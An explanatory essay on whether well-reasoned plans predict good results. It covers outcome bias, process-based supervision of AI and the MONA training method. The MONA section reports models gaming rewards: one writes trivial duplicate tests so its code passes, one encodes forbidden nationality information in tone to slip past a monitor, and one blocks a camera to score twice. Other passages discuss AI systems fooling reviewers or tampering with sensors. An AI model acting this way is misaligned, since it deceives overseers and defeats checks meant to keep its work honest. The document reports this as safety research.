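# Whether Sound Reasoning Behind a Plan Predicts Good Outcomes

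## What does it mean to judge a plan by its reasoning?

People can judge a plan by the reasoning behind it, which they can read when it is proposed, or by what happens afterwards. Decision researchers call how a choice is made the process and what follows from it the outcome. Judging by one often gives a different verdict from judging by the other. This matters for artificial intelligence because some AI systems will make plans whose consequences appear only after years. Process-based supervision is a proposal to train and check such systems on the quality of their reasoning steps, as judged by reviewers, because results arrive too late or the system can game them. Outcome-based supervision uses measured results instead. Whether process-based supervision makes sense depends a good deal on how well sound reasoning predicts good results, in people as well as machines.

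### From a convincing memo to a good result

Suppose a health minister has money for one ten-year programme against heart disease. Anna, an adviser, wants to screen every adult over forty for high blood pressure and treat those who have it. Ben, another adviser, wants to cut the salt in bread and processed food. Each has written a twenty-page memo. Most of the lives saved by either programme would be saved after the fifth year, but the minister has to choose this week. This choice is a long-horizon task, meaning one whose important consequences appear long after the decision, often months or years later.

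The minister can only read the memos, and what she wants is fewer deaths in ten years' time. Three links connect the one to the other:

apparent soundness → actual soundness → expected result → realised result

Apparent soundness is how good the reasoning looks to a reviewer. Actual soundness is how well the reasoning uses the evidence available at the time of the decision. The expected result is the plan's average result over the ways the world could turn out, given what is true when the minister chooses the plan. The realised result is what actually happens. The expected result can depend on facts that nobody has discovered yet, whereas actual soundness depends only on evidence that somebody could have used.

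Any of these links can break while the other two hold. Say Anna's memo is clear, confident and full of references, but she has left out the largest trial of screening, which found no benefit. The minister does not know the literature, so he is impressed by a memo that is badly reasoned. The other two links still hold, since the badly reasoned plan is a bad plan and saves few lives.

Now suppose Anna left nothing out, and the minister is right to judge her memo careful. But every trial took place in hospitals where nurses phoned patients who missed a dose. In ordinary towns, half the patients stop taking the pills within a year, and no one has measured this yet. Anna reasoned well from misleading evidence. Her programme had poor prospects from the start, and it performs poorly.

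The memo may also be as careful as it looks and rest on evidence that is a reasonably good guide to ordinary towns, so that screening is the better bet. But in the third year, purely by bad luck, contamination closes the main factory that makes the drug, and deaths barely fall.

Judging a plan by its writing or its outcome can give its author too little or too much credit. A badly written memo can contain excellent analysis, and a minister who picks the worse programme may still see deaths fall for unrelated reasons.

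To measure how firmly the links hold, many researchers report a correlation, written r, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how close the relationship between two quantities is to a straight line. If the ministry had scored 200 old memos and then counted the lives each programme saved, an r of 1 would mean that scores and lives saved lay exactly on a rising line. An r of 0 would mean no linear relation, and a negative r would mean that better-scoring memos tended to go with programmes that saved fewer lives.

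A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in comparable past cases. If 30 of 100 earlier screening programmes met their targets, the base rate is 30%, and an adviser who promises a 90% chance of success should explain to the minister why the figure is so much higher.

When advisers state probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. If Anna gives her programme a 70% chance of meeting its target, she scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it does and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 every time. One forecast is very little evidence, so researchers average the score over many.

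### Why one bad result does not prove a bad decision

Decision researchers have long distinguished between a decision's expected result and its actual one. In 1964, the Stanford engineer Ronald Howard helped pioneer decision analysis, his name for a set of methods for making hard choices under uncertainty. In Stanford Engineering's *Stanford Professor Ron Howard shares honors for pioneering 'decision analysis'*, he says that no one can judge "the quality of the decision from the quality of the outcome". Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote the psychologist Ward Edwards's remark that a decision is a bet, so its quality depends on "the stakes and the odds". Edwards called this a very familiar elementary point.

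For example, someone might offer you a choice between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300, with nothing otherwise. The gamble is worth more on average (0.8 × $300 = $240), but one in five people who take it will get nothing.

In Howard's method, the chooser assigns probabilities from what they know at the time, states how much risk they can tolerate, and takes the option that comes out best given both. Howard set this out in a 1968 article, which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. In his worked example, a cautious person prefers the lottery with the lower average payoff, valuing it the same as a certain $34 and the lottery with the higher average the same as a certain $28. So even in theory, a sound decision need not be the one with the best expected result in money. A minister who values every life saved equally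 can ignore this complication, but it matters to a family betting its savings.

Managers have more practical reasons not to grade decisions by results. ELITE Leadership Institute's *What's a Good Decision?* (2016) points out that results may not appear until much later, and that usually nobody sees what the rejected option would have produced. If the minister chooses screening, she will never learn how many lives she would have saved by reducing the salt in bread instead.

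Official guidance now comes close to this view. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), which draws on the experience of transport officials, recommends focusing more on how people reach decisions than on how the decisions turn out. It gives the example of poker, where the right play is the one most likely to win, even at 51%, and where players use "resulting" as a criticism for judging a play by a single hand. But one of the guide's four marks of a good decision is that the decision-maker's assessment accurately reflects how the world works, which takes more than sound reasoning. Anna would fail this standard through no fault of her own, because her hospital trials were misleading.

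Baron and Hershey still describe two situations in which results properly count as evidence. If the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some sign that the decision-maker knew of a danger and ignored it. This matters most when decision-makers have reason to deceive the people who evaluate them. And in a run of similar decisions, everyone can learn about the odds from the results, much as you can learn how many cards in an unfamiliar deck are red by drawing from it. Strictly, the decision analysts' rule applies only to a single result when the judge already knows everything relevant that the decision-maker knew.

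### Outcome bias

Baron and Hershey tested whether people outside the profession follow the rule, in experiments designed to remove the legitimate reasons for looking at results. In Experiment 1, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated the thinking behind medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician went ahead with the operation. The students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

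Across 140 matched pairs of ratings, students rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs, the failed version higher in 9%, and both the same in the rest. Each student saw both versions, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably shrank the effect. When the researchers later asked eight of the students whether results ought to count, seven said no, although all seven had shown the bias.

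A patient's death may suggest that the physician overlooked something, so Baron and Hershey moved to monetary gambles and told 40 new participants to assume that the roulette wheel was fair and that no information was hidden. One case was the choice above between $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from 30 to −30, the person who gambled scored 7.5 after winning and −6.5 after losing. The score of the person who took the safe $200 also depended on how the gamble would have turned out. It was 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

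The results of the last experiment are the hardest to explain by a lack of better evidence. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students, all from Baron's own course on thinking and decision-making, to imagine a classmate choosing decks of cards for both of them, with $20 each for a red card. In one version, the classmate drew first from a deck of unknown composition and then switched to an ordinary deck, half red and half black. Switching was a mistake after a red card, which was evidence in favour of the unknown deck, but right after a black one. A classmate who lost both times had therefore decided better than one who won both times. Yet of the students who read that the classmate won both times, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose again and 1 became less willing. Of those who read that the classmate lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

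These were small samples from one university. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people recruited online, after preregistering their main hypotheses. Each person saw only one outcome. The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. The gap was 0.77 standard deviations when the patient had made the decision and 1.10 when the physician had. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in a replication atlas, lists this replication as successful and lists no others. The study used a single scenario and had no version that left out the outcome, so it cannot show how much of the gap came from praise for success and how much from blame for failure.

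It also turned up a difference from 1988. Only 44 participants said that results should not count, and most of the rest thought they should. The 44 still rated the decision 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure. For everyone else, "bias" may be partly the wrong word, since they may hold a different view of what makes a decision good. (They answered that question after giving their rating, so some may have been defending it.)

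Aiyer and colleagues cite research from outside the laboratory showing that basketball coaches are more likely to change strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the loss was narrow and gave them almost no information. Studies of whether reasoning predicts results must therefore have reviewers rate the reasoning before they learn the results. Otherwise the results influence the ratings, and the two agree for that reason rather than because the reasoning predicted the results.

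### The opposite mistake

The lesson so far is that a careful adviser should not be blamed for bad luck. It does not follow that a plan with good reasoning behind it must be a good plan. *Decision Chain*, from the Decision Education Foundation, a charity that Howard co-founded, gives the standard examples: someone who applies for a job and fails to get it was still right to apply, and someone who skips car insurance for a year without an accident was still wrong to skip it. It adds that better decisions lead to better outcomes on average. That may be true, but it is a claim about the world and does not follow from the definition of a good decision. The definition gives even less reason to think that decisions which look better lead to better outcomes on average.

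Even professionals can appear to know more than they do. The oil-company researcher E. C. Capen, in a 1976 article that also appears in Howard and Matheson, asked more than 1,200 people at petroleum engineers' meetings to put ranges around the answers to ten factual questions, such as the length of the Amazon. Some groups had to give ranges that they were 90% sure contained the truth, others 98% or as little as 30%. The ranges missed about 68% of the time, roughly regardless of the confidence level Capen had asked for. Capen did not test how the ranges looked to readers, but a narrow range suggests knowledge that these people mostly lacked.

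AI reviewers have similar trouble. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, found that language models confuse agreement with quality. Models gave bare assertions 6 or 7 out of 7 for persuasiveness when their training had led them to believe the claim. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) reports a worse failure, in which an AI judge gave its top ranking to the advisory system whose decisions had the worst outcomes. That system recommended too many interventions, but its advice was long and confident, which such judges tend to reward. The researchers tested one family of judges on one task and scored outcomes against a standard they had defined themselves, so the result shows that a judge can rank the worst system first but not how often this happens.

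### Three questions about reasoning and results

"Does good reasoning predict good results?" runs together three questions that need different evidence:

- Does the quality of reasoning correlate with results?
- Does improving the reasoning improve the results?
- Does the correlation survive once people or machines earn rewards for reasoning that reviewers like?

If the ministry's archive shows a decent correlation between memo scores and lives saved, the reason might be that rich regions hire good analysts and also have good hospitals. In that case, teaching poor regions to write better memos would not save any lives. To find out whether training helps, the ministry would have to train some advisers, chosen at random, and compare their programmes with everyone else's. Training could also work even if the archive shows no correlation, for instance because past memos were all about equally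 weak.

If the ministry begins to pay advisers by memo score, some will reason more carefully, but others will learn which references and caveats please the reviewer, and their scores will rise without any improvement in their programmes. Process-based supervision creates the same kind of incentive, because training pushes an AI system towards whatever its reviewers score highly. So even if memo scores correlate with outcomes among advisers who had nothing to gain from pleasing the reviewer, that is weak evidence about an AI system trained to please its reviewers.

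## Why supervise an AI's reasoning when results come late?

The minister could ask an AI system for advice instead of Anna and Ben. To train that system on results, its developers would have to let it choose a heart-disease programme, wait ten years, count the deaths, adjust the system a little and start again, perhaps thousands of times. The alternative is to have people judge the advice as soon as they read it. Stuhlmüller and Byun made the case for this in April 2022, in Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. (Ought was a research organisation then building Elicit, an AI research assistant.)

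### The Ought argument

Stuhlmüller and Byun place AI systems on a spectrum from outcome-based to process-based. At the outcome end, developers adjust all of a system's parts together to improve one final measure, and nobody needs to know what any part does. Their example is MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without human examples. One of its components looks like a model of the game, but it was trained only to help pick winning moves, so it doesn't have to match anything a player would recognise. At the process end, people divide the task into steps they understand and supervise each step directly.

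An AI system that advises a business could sit anywhere on this spectrum. Its developers could use the profits that followed past trades, product launches and hires to train it to recommend what looks good in hindsight. Or they could train it to imitate decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor who has evaluated them thoroughly with the help of other AI tools. A mixed version would use a separate predictor of long-term profits to choose among several options that the supervisor likes about equally. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect most real systems to fall somewhere in the middle.

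People already rely on process when they have no results to learn from. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. Archaeologists date the oldest stone tools from the surrounding sediment, whose minerals preserve a record of the earth's magnetic field.

Nobody can judge a ten-year plan at a glance. Ought proposes breaking long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own, so that people can demonstrate or grade each one. To work out whether iron supplements would help a particular person, the steps might be to clarify the question, search for papers, check whether each paper describes a randomised trial on similar people, discard those that don't, and summarise the rest. A reviewer can grade any of these steps without waiting to see whether the person feels better. An AI system could also learn to break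 up the tasks.

Stuhlmüller and Byun say almost none of this is new, and give most of the credit to the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. In 2014, Christiano proposed "approval-directed agents", which act on an overseer's approval instead of pursuing results.

### What has to be true

The argument needs four premises, and each calls for a different kind of evidence.

- Results are late, costly or open to gaming. Researchers can time the results, and they can train a system on a measure to see whether the measure improves while the thing it stands for does not. The answer depends on the task: predicting what happens in 30 minutes gives quick feedback, and predicting what happens in 30 years gives almost none.
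- Reviewers can judge the steps. To test this, researchers can plant errors in some steps and count how many the reviewers catch. They would need to repeat the test on a system trained to please those reviewers.
- Sound steps add up to a sound plan. Here researchers can compare the grades of the steps with a full expert assessment of the whole plan.
- Sound plans tend to turn out well. The only direct test is to score plans, wait for the results and compare.

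Small errors add up quickly in a long plan. If each of a plan's 20 steps has an independent 95% chance of being sound, and one bad step ruins the plan, the whole plan has about a 36% chance of being sound (0.95²⁰). A reviewer who finds and fixes half the errors raises this to about 60%. Steps that are each reasonable can also conflict. Anna's staffing plan might require 2,000 extra nurses and her timetable might have every clinic opening by spring, when the country cannot train that many nurses by then.

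OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that feedback on each step improved performance more than feedback on the final answer. Mathematics is an unusually favourable case for this approach because a chain of valid steps guarantees a correct answer, whereas a screening programme can be based on sensible reasoning and still fail to save lives.

One reader of the Ought post doubted that people can follow the steps of a complex system. The reader argued that the failures of a system optimised for a known outcome may be easier to predict than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. Supervisors might then do better to spend their limited time defining the outcome more carefully. That seems right for tasks with quick, clear results, but it doesn't help the minister much.

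### Usefulness and safety

Ought gives two reasons to supervise reasoning, and one depends on more premises than the other. The usefulness claim, that AI systems trained this way could help with policy, long-range forecasting and other work where results are scarce, depends on all four. In particular, if approved reasoning does not predict results, the minister gains nothing by following it.

Developers cannot measure everything they care about, so they train AI systems on stand-ins, such as the number of deaths in an official register. Stuhlmüller and Byun worry that a capable enough system would eventually raise its score by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions, if that were easier than doing the job. The safety claim is that supervising reasoning, without ever training on the register, gives a system less incentive to tamper with it.

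The safety claim can hold even if the reviewers reward nothing but elegant prose. Their scores would then be no guide to how many lives a programme will save, and the AI system would learn to write elegant memos for useless programmes. But it would still gain nothing in training from falsifying the register, and the ministry could at least learn from the register that its programme had failed. Evidence that reasoning predicts results poorly is therefore a serious problem for the usefulness claim but a much smaller one for the safety claim.

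The safety on offer is limited, however. Reviewers can approve a plan that kills people, and the system still gains from misleading the reviewers.

### Karnofsky's version and Byrnes's objections

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, took up the idea in August 2022 in a post on how to align very powerful AI if it arrived soon. He said that he had it mainly from Christiano. In his version, an AI system thinks for a limited time about what to do next, does it, and repeats. It took a 7,000-word exchange of comments with Karnofsky before Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, could set out what was supposed to make this safe:

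- While the system thinks, it has no live internet access and no contact with people.
- From time to time, the developers pause it and judge how reasonable its proposed next step looks, without carrying the step out.
- They use that judgment to adjust only the thinking that the system has done since its previous step.

Byrnes imagines a system asked to design cheaper lidar, the laser sensors some cars use to measure distance. It thinks, then prints a first step, such as listing the existing designs and the cost of their parts. It thinks again and prints a smaller step, such as searching the patents. Auditors grade a random sample of these printouts. Karnofsky's version lets the system think for five hours in a way no human can read before it prints anything. Byrnes takes Ought's version to depend on limiting such hidden processing. He at first found the name "process-based" almost a shell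 game, because each printout is itself the outcome of a process that nobody sees.

Byrnes nevertheless accepts the narrow safety claim. Under ordinary training, a system might acquire a little money or influence without anyone noticing, do better at its task as a result, and so learn to do more of the same. This cannot happen if the training signal never depends on real-world events. He also points out that the audits teach the system to make its steps look better than they are, possibly with disinformation where auditors cannot check. Karnofsky replies that this is not the sort of habit that leads an AI system to escape human control, and Byrnes agrees.

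Byrnes and Karnofsky disagree about whether the system might acquire long-term goals anyway. Knowing what auditors expect to happen helps the system guess what they will approve, and their expectations are partly related to what will happen. Byrnes thinks training could therefore give the system preferences about the future itself, and that it might act on them against its developers' wishes in an unfamiliar situation. Karnofsky grants the possibility but considers it "noticeably less likely" than trouble from rewarding unintended results. Neither has an experiment that settles the matter.

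Byrnes feels more strongly about usefulness. Suppose an AI system designing an aeroplane proposes emailing the bolt supplier to ask what temperature it tempers its steel at. The email could be essential or a waste of time, and an auditor who hasn't worked on the design can't tell which. The auditor would have to pick out the one helpful proposal from a thousand or a million similar-looking ones, which could mean redoing much of the project.

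Proposals to gather information are even harder to judge. If the lidar system asks to buy a $225 laser safety standard, saying it is unsure of a rule, the auditor cannot tell whether it is really unsure or has learned that asking looks diligent. Auditors would also tend to reject good ideas that they do not understand. Byrnes's example is move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder before they saw that it was brilliant.

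Byrnes doubts that a system under this kind of supervision could achieve anything significant. He warns that his view assumes future AI will learn roughly as a human brain does over a lifetime, and may not apply to language models. His examples all give reasons to doubt that reviewers can judge the steps, and they matter most where the reviewer knows much less about the project than the system does.

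Some replies came in January 2025, in the comments on the blog post *MONA* by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind, who had turned the idea into a training method. One of the method's developers told Byrnes that it was the same idea Byrnes had described, and that it came from Christiano, partly through Uesato. Another reader worried that the system would learn actions that impress the judge and accomplish nothing. The reply was that an overseer of a restaurant booking might carelessly approve a click on the menu, but would then see the mistake and approve going back, so the system would be inefficient rather than useless. Another commenter argued that it is easier to fool people about the result of several weeks' work than about a single step. Both replies are reasonable for tasks like restaurant bookings, where a wrong step shows up at once, but a wrong step in a ten-year health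 programme may not show up for years.

### How MONA works

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It modifies reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system tries actions and training makes the actions that earned high rewards more likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with its own reward and with the rewards that follow:

credit for step *i* = *r*ᵢ + γ*r*ᵢ₊₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + …

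Here *r* is the reward at each step and γ is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. The sum allows training to discover long strategies, including ones that nobody wants. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, define a multi-step reward hack as an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward and needs at least two steps, neither of which is enough alone. Their method replaces the sum:

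credit for step *i* = immediate reward + approval

At each step, the system takes an action, and an overseer gives it an approval score based on how much they think it improves the prospects for everything that comes later. The overseer doesn't look at the action's eventual results, but can take as long as necessary, ask the system to explain itself or even commission a research project. Training then adjusts the system's behavior at that step using only that score, not later rewards, so the system learns to plan ahead only in ways that made sense to the overseer.

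Farquhar and colleagues prove that this kind of training gives the system an incentive to influence its current situation, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval, but no incentive to influence any later situation or reward. The system therefore has an incentive to fool the overseer, and MONA does not prevent this when fooling the overseer takes only a single step. The researchers argue that single steps are easier to check and, if developers keep them small, less dangerous.

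The MONA paper also proves that MONA would find the best possible strategy if the approval exactly equalled that strategy's expected future reward. This is a mathematical version of the usefulness claim, because the guarantee requires an overseer who predicts future reward perfectly.

### The MONA experiments

Farquhar and colleagues built three tasks in which cheating increases the reward. Two of them had two steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. In both, ordinary training and MONA used the same feedback, including a grade for the first step. They differed only in that ordinary training also counted the reward for the second step towards the first.

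In the programming task, the model wrote ten tests and then the code to be tested. Another model graded the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered, and the first model earned a reward when its code passed them. After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the model cheated. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on good tests that the researchers had held back. In a comparison of ten training runs per method, the model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but did better on the held-back tests.

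The loan task tested whether a model would hide its reasoning. The model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the application using only the summary. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

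The model given ordinary training scored above 0.4 while almost never triggering the monitor that looked for mentions of nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 favourably, and an English teacher with the same figures as having very little disposable income. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the swap did not affect its score.

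Models given ordinary training cheated in these tasks even though that training included a grade for the first step. Grading the reasoning is therefore not enough to prevent cheating if rewards for results can still shape that reasoning. But in both tasks the second step was still rewarded for results, and those results came immediately, so the experiments do not show that approval can replace results that take years to arrive.

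The third task was a simple game on a four-by-four grid, in which the player should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but a player who blocks the camera can push in two boxes and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the rates from the original researchers' published data for a version with a neural network:

| Training | Cheated | Behaved as intended |
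|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

The approval in this game came from a strategy that already played correctly, so the oversight was about as good as it can be. In a simpler version without a neural network, Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval. The player then succeeded less reliably unless training also let it look several steps ahead, but looking further ahead made cheating more likely.

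These tasks show that MONA can work, but they provide little evidence of how often it would be needed, because the researchers picked tasks where cheating was possible and easy to see. In a fourth task, a series of auctions that they left out of their main results, ordinary training never settled on the collusion they had expected, so there was no collusion for MONA to prevent.

### When approval depends on results

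Better information about results can make the approval worse. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a separate copy of the model, which training did not change, and used the quality of that copy's decision as the approval. The cheating returned, as the model learned to write summaries whose tone led the other copy to decide by nationality.

An overseer who merely predicts results well can cause the same problem. If the overseer relied on a prediction market, in which people bet on what will happen, the traders might spot the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly bet on a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would score well. Making an overseer more useful can therefore make it less safe, because an overseer who gets better at predicting the measured result may also start to reward cheating that the measure misses.

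Farquhar and colleagues do not guarantee that MONA prevents multi-step cheating, since a harmful path might happen to look best at every step. They intend it for future systems whose plans people cannot evaluate, and do not recommend it for current systems, whose cheating they consider mostly detectable.

Heath then replaced the ideal approval in the camera game with one learned from data, which is closer to what developers would have in practice. Two simple statistical models estimated how likely each action was to lead to the intended behaviour and to cheating, and the approval was the difference between the two estimates. In the best run, the player never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most versions only once. Heath notes that a player that fails at almost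 everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating may reflect incompetence rather than safety.

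## How well could reasoning predict results even if it were judged perfectly?

Suppose the minister found a reviewer who was never wrong about a plan's expected result. Some plans the reviewer approved would still fail, and some rejected plans would have worked, because luck can make the actual result differ from the expected one.

### The ceiling that luck sets

Suppose half of all planners succeed 60% of the time and the other half 40%, and a perfect reviewer knows which type each planner is. The correlation between a planner's type and the result of one plan is still only 0.20.

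The correlation can be calculated by counting each success as 1 and each failure as 0. The two success rates are each 0.1 from the average of 0.5, so their standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is 0.1. Individual results are either 0 or 1, each 0.5 from the average, so their standard deviation is 0.5. The correlation is the ratio of the two standard deviations, 0.1/0.5, or 0.2.

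Averaging several results from the same planner shrinks the part due to luck:

r = *s* / √(*s*² + *v*/*n*)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the planners' success rates (0.1), *v* is the variance that luck adds to one result (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both types), and *n* is the number of independent results. Variance is the square of the standard deviation.

An imperfect reviewer's ratings might correlate 0.5 with the planner's type. If the ratings are related to results only through the type, the two correlations multiply, so the ratings' correlation with a single result is 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10, compared with 0.20 for a perfect reviewer.

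| Results averaged | Type known exactly | Rating that correlates 0.5 with type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 25 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

With more results, the last column approaches 0.5 but never passes it. A correlation of 0.5 with type is respectable. A reviewer would reach about 0.5 if the ratings correlated 0.7 with actual soundness and actual soundness correlated 0.7 with the planner's success rate.

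A correlation of 0.10 between ratings and single results could mean that the reviewers were bad, or that they were fairly good but luck strongly affected the results. To tell which, researchers need to know roughly how high the correlation would be if the reviewers judged perfectly. They can also follow the same people over many results. Studies of forecasters have found that correlations for single forecasts differ from those for each forecaster's average.

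How well perfectly judged reasoning could predict results depends on how much planners differ as well as on luck. If half of planners succeeded 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the correlation between a planner's group and a single result would be 0.80. Differences between major-league baseball batters are much smaller. They get a hit in about 27% of their attempts, with a standard deviation between batters of about 2.5 percentage points. In *A Variance Explanation Paradox* (1985), the psychologist Abelson calculated that differences in skill explain about 0.3% of the variance in whether a batter gets a hit in one attempt, a correlation of 0.056. When he asked members of Yale's psychology department to guess the percentage of variance explained, the median of their 61 answers was 25%.

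Part of the reason is that all major league players are very good by ordinary standards. The same may be true of the advisers in a ministry that hires only competent people. In that case, reasoning could matter a great deal and still explain little of the difference between Anna's results and Ben's.

Nobody knows how accurately real-life outcomes could be predicted at best. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to get near that limit by predicting how many people would share a link on Twitter, using 852 million posts. Their best model explained 48% of the variance, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.69. A model that used only the user's past success did almost as well as one that used every measure they had, including past success. Models that used only the content explained less than 5%. That is discouraging for anyone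 who judges a memo without knowing its author's record, although the content measures were crude, such as the topic and the website, and nobody rated the quality of the writing or reasoning.

Martin and colleagues could not rule out that better data would raise the 48%, so they also simulated posts spreading through an artificial network, where they could give the predictor perfect knowledge. Predictions could then be much more accurate than with the real data, but small errors in estimating a post's appeal considerably lowered the limit on accuracy.

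### Why a low correlation can still be worth having

In the example, a correlation of 0.20 is the difference between succeeding 60% of the time and 40%, though it sounds negligible, especially to people who square it and say that it explains 4% of the variance. *A Simple, General Purpose Display of Magnitude of Experimental Effect* (Rosenthal and Rubin, 1982) recommends presenting correlations as pairs of success rates. A correlation of 0.32, for instance, becomes 66% and 34%.

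The conversion works when about half of all attempts succeed. Thompson and Schumacker (1997) found that it badly distorts the size of an effect when success rates are far from 50%. Suppose one group of planners succeeds 10% of the time and an equally large group 2%. The correlation between group and success is about 0.17. The conversion would turn this into success rates of 58% and 42%, which hides that one group succeeds five times as often as the other.

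Even the imperfect reviewer is useful. Suppose this reviewer labels half the planners "good" and half "poor", and the labels correlate 0.5 with the true types. Three-quarters of the planners labelled good are then the better type, so plans from this group succeed 55% of the time (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40%). A ministry that commissions 200 plans from the group can expect 110 successes, compared with 100 if it picks planners at random. The labels correlate only 0.10 with success, but if each success saves 1,000 lives, the ministry can expect to save 10,000 more lives by using them.

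The same happens in baseball, where a typical major-league player bats about 550 times a season (Funder and Ozer, 2019, *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*). Putting 550 into the formula raises Abelson's correlation from 0.056 to about 0.80. Funder and Ozer conclude that even a correlation of 0.05 can have important consequences after enough repetitions, though they accept that some effects level off or reverse when repeated. *Not all effects are indispensable* objects that people often assume effects accumulate this way without showing it, when several mechanisms are likely to be at work outside a study. For example, if the ministry gave its best advisers the hardest problems, their advantage in results could disappear.

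Luck has no chance to average out when a plan is carried out only once. Abelson imagines a team manager who needs a hit at a crucial moment and must choose a substitute batter. The manager should pick the best one available, but skill will have little to do with whether that batter gets a hit. The minister choosing a ten-year programme is in the same position. The better plan improves her chances as much as it would in any one of 200 decisions, but she gets only one result, which could easily be bad.

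She will also learn little about her advisers from that result. If she starts out thinking a planner is equally likely to be either type, one success should raise her probability that the planner is the better type from 50% to 60%.

### Choosing the best of a hundred plans

When there are many plans to choose from, even an honest and fairly accurate reviewer will overrate the winner. Suppose the minister has 100 plans, and each plan's rating is its true value plus a random error. The true values and the errors follow bell curves with the same spread. If everything is measured in standard deviations of true value, the ratings have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-rated plan looks about 2.5 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5 above average.

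True values and errors contribute equally to the spread of the ratings, so on average half of that lead is error. The plan's expected true value is about 1.8 above average.

The minister has still chosen well. A plan picked at random would be worth 0 on this scale, and a perfect reviewer would have found one worth about 2.5. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes the problem as an overoptimistic estimate of the value, not a bad decision. The problem is related to the winner's curse in bidding for contracts, where the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost.

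James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their simplest example, in which several options have the same true value and the estimates have independent errors. On average, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options and by 1.54 with ten.

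Ben-Haim also proves that if each estimate is right on average, the average error of the chosen option (its estimate minus its true value) cannot be negative. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its error is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero.

The optimizer's curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes an error in their simulation of three options with evenly spaced true values. When the gap between neighbouring values equals the standard deviation of the estimation error, the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time but overestimates the chosen option by an average of 0.54 standard deviations, rather than the 0.22 originally printed.

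The standard remedy is Bayesian, meaning that it combines the rating with what was known about such plans beforehand. In the bell-curve case, it pulls every rating towards the average:

corrected value = average + *w* × (rating − average)

*w* = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

When the two variances are equal, *w* is one half, and the corrected value of the best-rated plan is 1.8 rather than 3.5. A less accurate reviewer's ratings need a much larger correction. If ratings correlate only 0.5 with true value, *w* is one quarter, and the best-rated of 100 plans is rated about 5 standard deviations above average, but its true value is about 1.25 above.

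Correcting all the ratings by the same fraction doesn't change their order. But when some plans are harder to judge than others, the correction can change which plan ranks first. Suppose Ben's salt plan rests on good evidence, and the error in its rating has the same standard deviation as the true values. A rival's plan for a new vaccine is more speculative, and the standard deviation of its error is three times as large. Then *w* is 1/2 for the salt plan and 1/10 for the vaccine plan. If the salt plan is rated 1 above average and the vaccine plan 4 above, their corrected values are 0.5 and 0.4 above average, so the minister should choose the salt plan.

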